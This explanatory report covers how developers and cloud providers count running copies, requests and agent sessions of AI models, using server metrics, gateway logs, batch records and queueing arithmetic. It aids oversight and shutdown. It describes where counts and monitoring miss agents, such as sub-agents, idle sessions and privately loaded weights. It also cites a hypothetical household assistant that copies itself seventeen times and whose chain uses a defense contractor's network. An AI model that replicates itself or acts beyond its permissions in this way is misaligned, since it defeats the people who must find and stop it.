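# Tracking how many instances of an AI model a developer or cloud provider is running

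## What counts as a running instance, and who keeps the records

An AI model such as Claude or GPT is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. To run the model, a computer loads the weights onto chips and uses them to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the file can load as many copies as they have chips for, and each loaded copy can serve many people at once. So a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, may be running many copies of one model, and the number changes from second to second.

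Usually no single record shows how many instances of a model are running. Anyone who wants a count has to derive it from the billing meters, server-load monitors and debugging logs that developers and cloud providers keep. They also have to decide what to count, because engineers, lawyers and philosophers use "instance" to mean different things.

The number matters most when something has gone wrong. A developer that wants to stop a model everywhere can't tell whether it has succeeded unless it knows what was running to begin with. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares identifiers for individual agents with the process IDs of an operating system, which let an administrator find one misbehaving program and restrict it. (An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, so that it can use tools and act over many requests.)

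Investigators need the number too, often after the fact. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant in 2030 that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection, with help from other companies' models. Three months later the FBI visits because some AI in the chain used a defense contractor's network. By then several of the agents no longer exist, and it is unclear whether the assistant and its copies were one agent or eighteen. Arbel and his co-authors want to resolve this so that courts can hold someone liable, but a developer going through its own logs would face the same question.

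The number of running instances also affects what they can do together. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, whose developer advertises swarms of up to 100 sub-agents (agents started by another agent). Testing one agent alone gives little idea of what a hundred can do on a shared task.

### The path of one task

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a job on a user's own computer. Suppose the user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness, the software that runs the agent's loop, builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the folder and its restrictions, and the user's message. It sends the prompt over the internet in one request, along with a credential (a key or token that identifies the account).

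A request normally reaches a gateway first. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes one in operation at DHinfra.at, a shared computing service for researchers. This gateway routes and meters requests but runs no models. Researchers at partner institutions need only a key to use it, and it limits how many requests each model may handle at once. Separate software allots the chips, and a chip stays reserved only while its model is loaded. The gateway's meter therefore records use, and the allotment of chips is a separate record.

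A replica sits behind the gateway and is one copy of the weights, loaded on a group of chips and ready to answer requests. *ServerlessLLM* (2024) describes a design in which a router either sends each request to a machine already running the model or has a scheduler load the model onto free chips, so one extra request can add a whole replica. The replica generates its output piece by piece, usually while processing other people's requests. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) explains that servers process several requests together because it is more efficient.

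The output streams back to the harness, probably with no diagram yet. In Bolin's example, the first output is a tool call, a command to print the README. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again as a second request. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user and no further tool calls. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then. Codex sends the conversation history each time, so the server can answer without having stored the earlier requests. The next request also doesn't have to reach the same chips as the last one.

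Each step can leave a record, and different parties hold them.

| Step | Record | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The harness runs the agent's loop | Session log: model calls, tool calls, results | The customer, or whichever company hosts the agent |
| The gateway accepts a request | Request log and usage meter: credential, model, time, amount of text | The developer, cloud provider or reseller that runs the gateway |
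| A scheduler loads a replica | Allocation record: which model, which chips, since when | The operator of the chips, a developer or cloud provider |
| The replica generates output | Server metrics: requests in progress and waiting | The operator of the model server |
| A tool acts on a file or website | Logs of that computer or service | The customer, or the owner of the service |

A reseller is a business or person that buys access to a model and passes it on to users whom the developer does not know. Requests may therefore pass through several gateways, each with its own log, and the developer's log may contain only the reseller's credential. Even without a reseller, a credential is a poor guide to the number of agents, because ten agents using one key can look like one busy customer. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that access tokens usually belong to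 a user or a device, and that accounts separate one user's AI activity from another's but do not separate the activity within a single account.

The harness's record would settle much of this, but the model's developer often doesn't have it. Codex CLI can send its requests to any server that supports the right interface, so somebody could run OpenAI's harness without OpenAI's servers receiving anything. Bolin also mentions customers who have opted for "zero data retention". OpenAI keeps a decryption key for these customers but not their data.

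Records are better when the developer hosts the agent. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a service in which Anthropic runs the harness and logs every model call, tool call and result in each session. The log is append-only, meaning that software can add entries but not alter old ones. Anyone with access to it can reconstruct the whole run. However, these logs cover only the agents that customers choose to run on the service.

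### Replicas, requests and sessions

Engineers who plan computing capacity tend to count replicas, which are copies of a model that can each serve requests. *SageServe* (2025), which describes a system for adjusting the number of loaded models to demand, uses "model instance" to mean one such copy, running on one or more virtual machines.

A request in progress is a single call whose output the server has not finished. A session is the series of requests that make up one agent's continuous piece of work, and most writers on accountability mean something close to a session by "instance". Chan and colleagues define an instance by a context window (the text a model can take into account in one call) and an initial user, which they say is roughly a chat session. The philosopher Chalmers takes a similar view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that people who talk to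 a model are dealing with a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation. He rejects the idea that they are dealing with the copy loaded on the hardware because, as Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, a chat shares its chips with other chats and can move to different ones without the user noticing.

Different ways of counting instances can give very different numbers. In an invented example, a developer has two replicas of a model loaded, and at noon ten agents have work open. Four of the agents are receiving output from the model, three are waiting for a command to finish on a computer, and three are waiting for their user to answer a question.

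| Unit | Active at noon | Started during the day |
|---|---|---|
| Replica | 2 | 3 (one crashed and the operator restarted it) |
| Request | 4 | 2,400 |
| Session | 10 | 60 |

All six numbers are correct, and somebody could report any of them as "the number of instances", so a figure is close to useless without its unit.

It can also be hard to tell where one session ends and another begins. Under the definition of Chan and colleagues, a user who asks a chatbot to regenerate its answer creates a new instance, so three regenerations leave four instances in what looks like one chat. But when a long conversation nears the limit of the context window, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and carries on, and it would be odd to call the result a new agent. Congdon also observes that some versions of GPT-5 send each message to one of several internal models, so a single conversation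 can belong in the counts of two models.

The six waiting agents in the example are all active for the purpose of stopping them, but they are the most likely to be left out of a count. Once the model has asked for a tool, its output is complete and the request is over. The server may keep some cached results to reduce the computation needed for the next request, but it is generating nothing for that agent, so a count of requests in progress will omit it. Meanwhile, the agent's command may be deleting files or sending email. The agents waiting for a person will start again as soon as somebody replies.

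Companies that host agents record some of this. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives each session on its AgentCore service one of three states. An active session is processing a request or running a background task, and AWS relies on the agent's own code to report background tasks. An idle session is processing nothing but is still "maintaining context while waiting for next interaction". A stopped session no longer has a machine, which by default happens after 15 minutes of inactivity or 8 hours in total. The next call makes a stopped session active again on a new machine, so a count of running machines leaves out agents that could come back.

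The waits can be long. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* gives an idle time-out range of 60 seconds to 8 hours on one type of machine and up to 14 days on another, which AWS confusingly calls "Instances". InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft's hosted agents also restore their state when a session resumes after an idle period or a restart. In Anthropic's hosted service, the model can begin work before it has a container (an isolated environment for running code), so a count of containers would also miss sessions at the beginning.

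### Active now, or started over a period

The two columns of numbers in the example also differ in that the first is a concurrent count, the number active at one moment, and the second is a cumulative count, the number started over a period. A developer about to stop a model needs the concurrent count. An investigator who wants to know which agents could have caused an incident last Tuesday needs every session that was open at any point that day, including those that started on Monday.

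Software products can blur the difference between instances that are running now and those that have finished. Flowable, which makes software for managing business processes, has a page that lists the AI agents in a customer's system. Flowable's *Agent Instances* defines an agent instance as "a running or completed execution" of an agent, so the length of the list is a cumulative count that a reader could easily mistake for the number of agents now running. The document names filters for the agent's definition, its ID, the work it belongs to and the user who started it, but none for whether it is still running. Flowable's *Action Instances* does describe such a filter for simpler automated actions. To find out which agents are running, an administrator would have to look at the individual calls, which Flowable logs with start and end times.

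Nintex's *Agent Instances*, the documentation for a rival product in private testing, describes a default list of running instances that includes only those started in the last five days. An agent that has been running for a week doesn't appear until someone changes the setting, though administrators would probably most like to know about long-running agents.

A formula from queueing theory can convert between the number of instances running at once and the cumulative count. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives it as L = λW, where L is the average number of items in a system, λ is the average rate at which they arrive, and W is the average time each one stays. If 1,000 requests arrive every second and each lasts 20 seconds, then on average 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 are in progress. Over an hour, the cumulative count would be 3.6 million.

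If N requests arrive and finish in a period of length T, and A is the total time they spend in progress, then the average number in progress is A/T, the arrival rate is N/T and the average duration is A/N. When the arrival rate is multiplied by the average duration, N cancels and leaves A/T, the average number in progress.

Little's formula doesn't require a steady flow of requests or depend on the order in which the server handles them, and Little stresses that it is exact for any finite, measured period. But it gives only an average, so it can't show whether a system that averaged 20,000 requests in progress over a day had 60,000 at its busiest moment.

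The version of Little's law for a system that is already busy at the start of the period counts the items already present as well as new arrivals, and includes only the time they spend inside the period. This hardly matters for 20-second requests measured over an hour, but it matters a lot for agent sessions that stay open for days, because a log of the sessions that started today leaves out those still open from last week.

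Duration can matter more than volume. If 50,000 sessions start every day, about 1,040 are open at a time when they last half an hour on average, and 150,000 are open when they last three days. The law also works for each class of item separately, so an operator can calculate the number for each kind of use and add up the results. If 900 of the 1,000 requests per second are short chats of 10 seconds and the other 100 are agent requests of 110 seconds, then 9,000 chat requests and 11,000 agent requests are in progress at a time. The agent requests are more than half of those in progress, though only a tenth of those that arrive.

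The formula can't correct for counting the wrong unit. Little describes a supermarket that puts radio tags on its carts to learn how long customers stay, and he admits that the tags track carts, which several people may share. Request logs have the same weakness. Suppose each replica handles 50 requests at once, and each agent makes one request at a time and spends a quarter of its session waiting for the model. Then 20,000 requests in progress means 400 replicas and 80,000 open sessions. The server operator can check the number of replicas directly, but the number of sessions depends on the one-quarter figure, which has to come from session logs that are often on customers' machines.

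## Counting at the inference server: model copies and requests in progress

OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about the software that serves their models, but open-source systems do similar work. vLLM, one of the best documented, is a server program that runs a model on one or more chips and answers requests. Larger services use software such as llm-d or NVIDIA's Dynamo to route requests among many of these servers.

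### Starting and stopping replicas

To start a replica, the operator's software picks a machine with free chips and launches a server program there. The program copies the weights from storage into the chips' memory. One replica can span several chips, each holding part of the weights. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran each model as a single replica across two NVIDIA H100 chips. Much of the memory left after loading the weights goes to the KV cache, where the server keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed. Once the weights are loaded, the router can start sending requests to the replica.

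An autoscaler then adds or removes replicas as demand changes. Autoscalers usually rely on queue length rather than chip utilization. llm-d's *Workload Autoscaling* explains that utilization often sits near 100% whenever a server is processing a batch, whatever the load. A utilization chart is therefore no use for counting requests either. The example in AWS's *Autoscale AI inference with HPA and KEDA* adds vLLM replicas when either the queue length or the 95th-percentile response time passes a threshold. The same tool can remove every replica of a model that nobody is using.

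Adding or removing replicas takes time. NVIDIA's *Planner Guide* gives a default of 180 seconds between scaling decisions based on throughput, and NVIDIA advises operators to leave enough time between decisions for a server to start or stop. During a change, the autoscaler's target, the number of replicas holding chips and the number ready to answer requests can all differ. For a shutdown, the number holding chips is the safest to use, because a replica that is still loading may be answering requests a few minutes later.

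NVIDIA warns that when Dynamo removes a server, it doesn't wait for requests in progress to finish, so some of them fail. An agent whose request has failed may well send it again, so that one step of its work is recorded as two requests.

### Many requests on one replica

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token normally takes one pass through the model. Earlier serving systems grouped requests into a batch and ran it until every request had finished, so a short answer had to wait for the longest one. Orca, a research system from 2022, changed the batch after each pass instead. The server removes finished requests, adds some from the queue and runs the next pass, which produces one more token for each request in the batch. Engineers now call this continuous batching.

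*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) introduced vLLM and its memory method, PagedAttention. PagedAttention uses memory better by dividing each request's KV cache into blocks that the server can put wherever there is room, much as an operating system does with a program's memory. In the paper's tests, vLLM handled two to four times as much work as the best earlier systems. Current servers still work in this general way. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, describe each pass as computing one new token for every request in the batch.

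The number of requests that fit on a replica varies, because long conversations take up more memory than short ones. When Yuan and colleagues ran 15 agents at once on command-line tasks, using one Qwen model, the server found almost all of the agents' earlier text in its cache. With 20 agents, the server began removing some agents' text from memory to make room for others'. On a set of data-analysis tasks, the same model on the same chips could handle 5 agents but not 10. An operator who estimates requests in progress by multiplying the number of replicas by a typical number of requests per replica could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

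### What the server reports

Each vLLM server publishes live figures that other programs can read over the network. The most useful for counting are `vllm:num_requests_running`, which vLLM's *Production Metrics* defines as the number of requests in model execution batches, and `vllm:num_requests_waiting`, the number in the queue.

To count requests in progress, the operator should add the running and waiting requests, since a user or an agent made each of them. vLLM's *Metrics* says that the server can also return a running request to the queue when it needs memory for others. On an overloaded server, the number of running requests can therefore stay level or fall while demand rises.

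The operator then adds up the figures from every server that runs the model. llm-d's *PromQL Query Reference* includes a query for waiting requests, grouped by server and model. It also advises against substituting zero for missing chip metrics. The same advice applies to request counts, because a server that has stopped reporting may still be running.

Both figures go up and down, and a server reports only their latest values, so a monitoring program, often Prometheus, has to collect and store them at intervals. vLLM's documentation mentions collecting them every second, while an example in llm-d's *Collect Metrics* uses an interval of 15 seconds. Prometheus's default is one minute. vLLM also writes both figures to its log every five seconds.

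Many requests start and finish between two samples. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4,300 sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and found that the model generated for a median of 5.7 seconds at a time. A request of that length has about a 10% chance of appearing in samples taken once a minute, and about a 38% chance with samples every 15 seconds. This doesn't bias the average, since samples catch requests in proportion to how long they last, but it can hide a peak. If an agent starts 500 sub-agents that each make one ten-second request, and all of them finish before the next sample, the stored figures won't include those requests.

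Running totals include short requests that the samples miss. vLLM keeps a total of finished requests and records how long each one took from arrival to its last token. An operator can use these records and Little's law to estimate the average number of requests in progress. If the requests that finished in an hour took a combined 7.2 million seconds, then an average of about 2,000 were in progress at a time. However, vLLM records a request's time only when the request finishes, so a long request can count towards the wrong hour. The totals also reset to zero when a server restarts, and a crash erases any data recorded since the last collection.

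### One request on two machines

A server handles a request in two stages. It first reads the whole input (prefill), then generates the output token by token (decode). The stages put different demands on the chips, so some operators run them on separate servers, each with its own copy of the weights. vLLM's *Disaggregated Prefilling (experimental)* still labels this setup experimental, although llm-d, AWS and NVIDIA all document ways to use it.

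AWS's *Disaggregated Inference* sets out the steps:

1. A proxy receives the request and sends it to a prefill server, with an instruction to generate only one token.
2. The prefill server reads the input, fills its KV cache, discards the token and tells the proxy where the cache is.
3. The proxy sends the request to a decode server, which copies the cache across the network.
4. The decode server generates the whole output and streams it back through the proxy.

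Each server treats its part as a separate request, so adding up the finished requests from both will probably count the user's request twice. The live request counts are less affected, because the proxy waits for the first server before it calls the second. But AWS also describes a faster mode in which the proxy contacts both servers at once, which can cause double-counting in the live counts too.

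Counting only at the decode servers would miss requests still at the prefill stage. The proxy is a better place to count because each request arrives there once. An operator with only server metrics should check which servers they cover, because llm-d's standard monitoring component collects from decode servers, and prefill servers need an additional one. llm-d added a way to trace a single request through both stages only in version 0.9.

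The split also complicates the count of replicas. In an example from InfoQ (2026), an airline's app runs on one prefill server and one decode server. When bad weather leads 200 users to send complicated rerouting requests, Dynamo adds a second prefill server within minutes. The chips now hold three copies of the weights, and a developer that wants to remove the model from every chip should count all three, even though only one generates answers.

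### From requests to open agents

An agent has no request in progress while it runs a command or waits for its user. Let d be the fraction of the time an agent is open that it spends with a request in progress. Then:

open agents = requests in progress ÷ d

In the earlier example d was 0.25, so 20,000 requests in progress meant 80,000 open agents. If d were 0.1, the same number of requests would mean 200,000 open agents. The formula assumes that each agent makes one request at a time and that the operator has already left out requests from ordinary chats.

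The value of d depends on how it is averaged. Suppose nine sessions last 5 minutes each, with 2 minutes of generation, and one session lasts 10 hours, with 20 minutes of generation. The median session spends 40% of its time generating, but the ten sessions together were open for 645 minutes and spent 38 of them generating, or about 6%. The formula should use the 6% figure because the long session is the most likely to be open at any given moment.

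Real sessions are similarly lopsided. In the data that Zhu and colleagues collected from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026, the median session lasted about 5 minutes and the average one lasted 8.2 hours. The model was generating for 3.3% of total session time, tools were running for 4.8%, and almost all the rest was spent waiting for the user. With each wait for the user capped at one hour, generation's share rose to 14.5%. It was 41% of the time an agent spent working on a user's request. They measured generation from the last input to the last output, so it includes time in the server's queue and corresponds to a count of running plus waiting requests.

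Chang and colleagues used a much larger sample of 35,037 coding-agent sessions from one day of a deployed product. The median session spent only 20% of its lifetime on generation and tools combined. That figure can't be used directly in the formula, because it includes tool time and is a median of separate sessions, but it supports a low d for agents that people supervise.

Agents that work without a person have a much higher d. When Yuan and colleagues ran Claude Code unattended on benchmark tasks, generation took 71% to 98% of the running time. But d depends heavily on the kind of work. Chang and colleagues also tested an automated research agent that spent 90% of its time running experiments, which left at most 10% for the model.

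| Agents measured | d | Open agents if 20,000 requests are in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues: whole sessions, including waits for the user | 0.033 | 606,000 |
| The same sessions, with each wait capped at one hour | 0.145 | 138,000 |
| The same sessions, only while the agent works on a request from its user | 0.41 | 49,000 |
| Yuan and colleagues: benchmark tasks without a user | 0.71 to 0.98 | 20,000 to 28,000 |
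| Chang and colleagues: automated research agent | 0.10 at most | 200,000 or more |

The first and third rows describe the same developers, but the first figure is twelve times the third. The third row includes only agents at work, while the first also includes those waiting for somebody to reply. A developer trying to stop an incident in progress would probably want the number of working agents first, then the larger number to find agents that could start again.

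These values of d may not be safe to apply to another service without checking. The 43 developers in the *TraceLab* study recorded their own research work, and customer-service agents could behave differently. Within one service, d also changes over the day. Chang and colleagues found that some sessions stayed open overnight without making requests, so using a daytime value of d at night would greatly undercount open agents.

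Server speed also affects d. When Yuan and colleagues raised the number of agents on one server from 15 to 25, each request's output slowed from about 30 tokens per second to 10. If 1,000 agents each generate for 1 minute in every 10, d is 0.1 and 100 requests are in progress. If generation becomes three times slower, the same work takes 3 minutes and the full cycle takes 12, so d rises to 0.25 and 250 requests are in progress. An operator still using 0.1 would estimate 2,500 agents instead of 1,000.

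Sub-agents cause a different problem because they send requests to the server while their parent has none in progress. Yuan and colleagues treated a sub-agent's work as part of its parent's tool call, and on one set of general research tasks these calls averaged 5 to 15 minutes, depending on the model. Dividing all requests in progress by the parent's d therefore gives neither the number of main agents nor the total number of agents.

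An operator can narrow the range by measuring d on a sample of its customers' sessions, if it can get their logs. With server metrics alone, it might only be able to estimate that 20,000 agent requests mean between 20,000 and 600,000 open agents.

### Where the replica count holds up

The most reliable count is the number of replicas behind a managed production service, because the service needs an accurate list of them to work. Red Hat (2026) explains that the router in llm-d checks every model server before it forwards a request. A replica missing from the list would receive no traffic while occupying expensive chips, so somebody would probably notice. Replicas also tend to run much longer than requests, so even sampling once a minute will miss few of them.

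However, the list covers only that service. A researcher with access to the weights can load them on a research cluster with a short script, and the production router will have no record. Monitoring can also miss official servers. Red Hat's *Chapter 10. Distributed Inference with llm-d observability* explains that its OpenShift platform sets up metrics collection automatically, while operators have to set it up by hand on other systems based on Kubernetes, the standard software for running programs across a cluster. Google's version can detect vLLM servers automatically, but under llm-d's instructions, operators add servers that run NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM manually. The best check is to compare the list with the scheduler's record of chips in use, and to ask what is running on any that are not accounted for in the list.

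Little-used checkpoints are also easy to overlook because they can restart after being shut down. If the autoscaler removes every replica of an idle checkpoint, the count is correctly zero, but the next request can bring the checkpoint back. To be sure a checkpoint stays off, a developer has to disable the deployment or remove access to the weights, and doing so requires a list of everything the service can load.

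An accurate count of replicas can still miscount models, because one replica can serve several fine-tuned variants. Many variants consist of a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, that a server applies on top of the original model. A replica can hold several adapters and process requests for different variants in the same batch. vLLM reports the number of requests for each adapter, but it puts them all in one comma-separated text string, which its developers call "quite misguided". The number attached to that string is the current time, so a dashboard that charts it will show nothing useful. An operator who needs to stop one variant has to block requests for its adapter, because shutting down the replica would also stop the others.

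Routers like the one in some versions of GPT-5 can change which model answers without notifying the user. A count at the servers handles this fairly well, because vLLM labels every figure with the name of the model it is serving. But the label won't show the change if an operator loads a new checkpoint under the old name. A count based on the model each customer requested is more likely to be wrong, because the router chooses the model after the customer sends the request.

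## Request logs, usage records and batch jobs

Server metrics show how many requests are in progress on each model, but they usually can't identify the customers who sent them. The gateway can, because it checks a credential before accepting a request and the request has to be billed to someone.

### What the gateway records

A gateway typically logs one line per request, with the time, the customer's account and key, the exact model version, the number of input and output tokens, and a status code showing whether the request succeeded. Developers rarely publish the format of their internal logs, but the usage reports they give customers contain many of the same fields. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* describes reports that customers can break down by key, model, type of service and workspace (a subdivision of a customer's account). OpenAI's similar reports can also separate out requests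 made through its Agents API, but the only other label is "unlabeled", which presumably covers agents that customers run with their own software.

Usage reports contain totals, not individual requests. Anthropic's reports add up tokens by the minute, hour or day, and its guide describes no count of requests, but OpenAI's reports include one. A sample in OpenAI's *How to use the Usage API and Cost API* has 470 requests over about six and a half hours, or one every 50 seconds on average. The total would be the same whether the requests arrived evenly and took two seconds each, with no two in progress together, or were all sent at once, with 470 in progress together. An operator needs the individual log lines to tell which happened.

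The reports also arrive late. Anthropic's usage data normally appears within five minutes of a request's completion, so a request that runs from noon until 1:00 might not show up until 1:05. The data is adequate for reconstructing past activity, but not for finding out what is running now. Cost reports are less useful still, because Anthropic provides them only as daily totals and leaves out its Priority Tier, which it bills differently.

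Providers keep separate logs to detect misuse, and these can include prompts and responses. OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs may also contain the results of classifiers, which are automated checks for harmful content. Providers also store content when a feature needs it, for example so that a customer can return to a conversation.

| Record | What it contains | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|---|
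| OpenAI: abuse monitoring log | Prompts, responses, classifier results | Up to 30 days by default |
| OpenAI: saved conversations | The conversation | Until somebody deletes it |
| Anthropic: its most capable models | Prompts and outputs | 30 days |
| Anthropic: hosted agents | The transcript of each session | Until the customer deletes it |
| Anthropic: content flagged as possible misuse | Prompts and outputs | Up to 2 years |
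| Anthropic: Claude Code and Cowork sessions on users' machines, where its Compliance API captures them | Transcripts | 6 years by default |

The Anthropic retention periods come from Anthropic's *API and data retention*, which is unclear about the default for older models. It includes a general commitment not to retain conversations by default, but it also describes 30 days as the "standard" setting for a workspace. An investigator who starts two months after an incident could find transcripts for one customer and no content for another.

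### Computing a count from start and end times

A log with a start and an end time for every request can give the number in progress at any moment. Here is an invented log of four requests:

| Request | Key | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12:00:00 | 12:00:20 |
| B | 1 | 12:00:05 | 12:00:10 |
| C | 2 | 12:00:08 | 12:00:30 |
| D | 1 | 12:00:20 | 12:00:25 |

To compute the count:

1. Write +1 at every start time and −1 at every end time.
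2. Sort these entries by time. If a request ends at the same instant as another starts, put the end first.
3. Go through the list and keep a running total.

The total rises to 1, 2 and then 3 as A, B and C start. It falls to 2 when B ends, stays at 2 when D replaces A, and drops to zero by 12:00:30. The log shows the peak of 3, which lasts only two seconds. A monitoring program that sampled the server every 15 seconds from noon would have stored 1, 2 and 0 and missed that peak.

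The durations of the four requests in these lines add up to 52 seconds over a 30-second period, so about 1.7 requests were in progress on average. An operator can calculate the average for one key or one model by using only its lines.

To count the requests in progress at noon, the operator needs every request that started before noon and had not finished by then. The log therefore has to go back from noon by at least the longest time the service allows a request to run.

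Request D starts when request A ends and uses the same key, so A and D may be two steps of one agent's work. But they could just as easily come from two people who share a key, so grouping requests into sessions takes evidence beyond timing and the key.

### Errors in the count

Suppose again that 1,000 requests arrive every second and each lasts 20 seconds, so that 20,000 are in progress at any time. Small faults in the log can change this figure a lot.

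A server or gateway that crashes may never record the end of a request. If a service receives 1,000 requests per second, one in a thousand has no end time, and the operator treats those as still running, the count gains one false entry per second, or 86,400 in a day. By the next day, most of the requests counted as running would already have ended. Operators usually correct for this by assuming that a request ended when it reached the time limit. With a ten-minute limit, the count never includes more than about 600 false entries.

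Some gateways log a request only when it finishes, so their logs work well for past periods but omit requests still in progress. To get a live count, the gateway must also log each request when it starts.

**Clock differences.** If the gateway records when a request starts and the model server records when it ends, their clocks need to agree. If the server's clock is two seconds behind the gateway's, every request appears two seconds shorter than it was. At 1,000 requests per second, the computed count is then 2,000 too low, an error of 10% if requests last 20 seconds and 40% if they last five. The operator can avoid this by having one machine measure each request's duration.

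**Retries.** A customer's software may give up on a slow request and send it again while the server is still working on the first copy. The request count is correct because two requests are in progress, but an estimate of the number of agents will be too high. The gateway can also automatically resend a failed request to another server and log both attempts. The operator should count these as one customer request, which is easy if both log lines carry the same request ID but is otherwise close to guesswork.

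Retries usually inflate cumulative counts more than concurrent ones. If 5% of requests fail immediately and clients resend them, an hourly total of 3.6 million becomes 3.78 million. The failed attempts add almost nothing to the number of requests in progress because they last so briefly.

**Sampled log lines.** Storing every log line is expensive, so an operator may keep a random one in a hundred and multiply the count by 100. This works fairly well for large totals. With 20,000 requests in progress, the typical error is about 1,400, or 7%. It is unreliable for small customers, because if an API key has only 50 requests in progress, there is a 61% chance that the sample contains none of them.

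Log lines lost by accident are harder to correct for, because nobody knows what share is missing. Logging systems also tend to lose lines when they are overloaded, which is when the peak count matters most.

A developer's own researchers, automated tests and training runs may bypass the gateway and send requests straight to the model servers, in which case the billing system wouldn't normally record them. Requests that do pass through billing can still lack an identified owner. For example, Anthropic doesn't associate use of its Workbench, a tool for trying out prompts, with any API key.

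The operator can estimate how many requests the gateway misses by comparing its count with the server metrics for the same minute. If the servers have 24,000 requests running or waiting and the gateway's log shows 20,000, about 4,000 either bypassed the gateway or are missing from its log. Neither count would include requests to a model that a researcher started privately.

### Batch jobs

Customers who don't need an immediate answer can submit a batch job, a file of many requests that the provider processes at its own pace. According to Anthropic's *Batch processing*, one batch can contain up to 100,000 requests or 256 MB of data, whichever comes first. Most batches finish within an hour, and any requests not completed within 24 hours expire. Batch requests cost half the normal price. The limit was 10,000 requests per batch in 2024, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Message Batches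 API*. OpenAI's limit in 2025 was 50,000 requests per batch with a 24-hour window, and Google also aimed to complete Gemini batches within 24 hours.

Take a full Anthropic batch in which each request needs 30 seconds. The total is 100,000 × 30 = 3 million seconds of work. The number of requests in progress depends on how fast the provider chooses to get through it:

| Time taken | Average requests in progress | Replicas, at 50 requests each | Requests finished per minute |
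|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 35 | 1 | 69 |
| 1 hour | 833 | 17 | 1,667 |
| 10 minutes | 5,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

In each case, the customer submitted one job and would pay the same amount. If an "instance" is a context window and an initial user, as Chan and colleagues define it, the job created 100,000 instances whichever row applies.

The provider's record of the batch doesn't show how many requests ran at the same time. Anthropic's batch record gives a creation time, an end time and the number of requests with each status. In the documentation's example, both requests in a two-request batch are counted as "processing" as soon as the batch is created. Anyone who added up the "processing" counts across all batches would therefore include 100,000 requests for this job when only 35 might be running.

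Dividing a batch's work by the time between its creation and completion gives the average number of requests in progress, but this can mislead too. For example, a batch could wait in a queue for 23 hours and then run in one hour with 833 requests in progress. The average over the 24 hours would be about 35.

The request log is the best source if it records when each request reached a model server. If it instead records when the customer submitted the file, all 100,000 requests seem to begin at once. Server metrics are also reliable for running requests, but they may leave out those still waiting, because a provider can hold a batch in a separate queue and release a few requests at a time.

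Minute-by-minute usage reports offer a rougher check. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let customers filter these reports for batch work. If each request produces 500 tokens, the job would generate about 35,000 tokens per minute if spread over 24 hours, or 833,000 per minute if finished in one hour. The check works only if the provider assigns tokens to the minute each request ran. If it assigns them all to the minute the batch ended, the report would show a single spike however long the job took.

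Agents can also use batches. Anthropic accepts tool use and multi-turn conversations in a batch, so a request can end with a tool call. The customer's software could then run the tool and submit the next step in another batch. Such an agent might make only one request a day while it is partway through a task, so a count of requests in progress would rarely include it.

On some models, Anthropic lets a batch request produce up to 300,000 tokens, which can take more than an hour. Assuming a typical request time of 30 seconds for every batch would badly undercount the instances running these long requests.

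A developer trying to stop a model has to cancel waiting requests, or they will start later. Blocking new requests from a customer might not affect a batch that the provider has already accepted. Anthropic allows customers to cancel a batch in progress but warns that cancellation may not take effect immediately. The developer should therefore go through the list of unfinished batches and then check the servers to confirm that the requests have stopped.

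Batch jobs leave good records because the provider must store a file to process it later. Anthropic keeps the requests and results for up to 29 days after the batch is created, and OpenAI keeps batch data until someone deletes it. Neither company's batch service is eligible for zero data retention.

### Zero-retention agreements

Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider doesn't store a customer's prompts or the model's responses after returning each response. OpenAI and Anthropic both require customers to get approval first. OpenAI also has a weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps most content out of the safety logs but still lets features such as saved responses store it.

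The agreements have exceptions. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material. Anthropic also doesn't allow zero retention for Claude Fable 5 and its other most capable models unless it expressly authorizes an exception. Customers who haven't turned on 30-day retention get an error when they try to use Fable 5.

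Customers have good reasons to want these agreements. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes businesses with strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. A business may also have to notify its own customers and change contracts for each additional supplier that stores sensitive data. Nobody can steal data from a provider, or obtain it from the provider by court order, if the provider doesn't store it.

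However, a count doesn't require any of this content. The operator needs the key, the model, and the start and end times, plus a session identifier if it is counting sessions.

Metadata can still be sensitive. If a law firm's requests triple on a Sunday night, someone with access to the log might guess that a deal is close. But the provider already has to track each customer's usage to charge for it. Keeping the times of individual requests adds a little to what the provider knows, but much less than keeping the documents would.

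Providers do not necessarily keep the metadata. OpenAI's agreement excludes "customer content" from the safety logs. OpenAI's rules on where it stores data classify metadata, usage statistics and billing information separately, as "system data", and its table of retention periods has no entry for that category. Anthropic says it retains its safety classifiers' results under zero retention, and it can keep Claude Code's usage statistics when a customer has turned on metrics logging.

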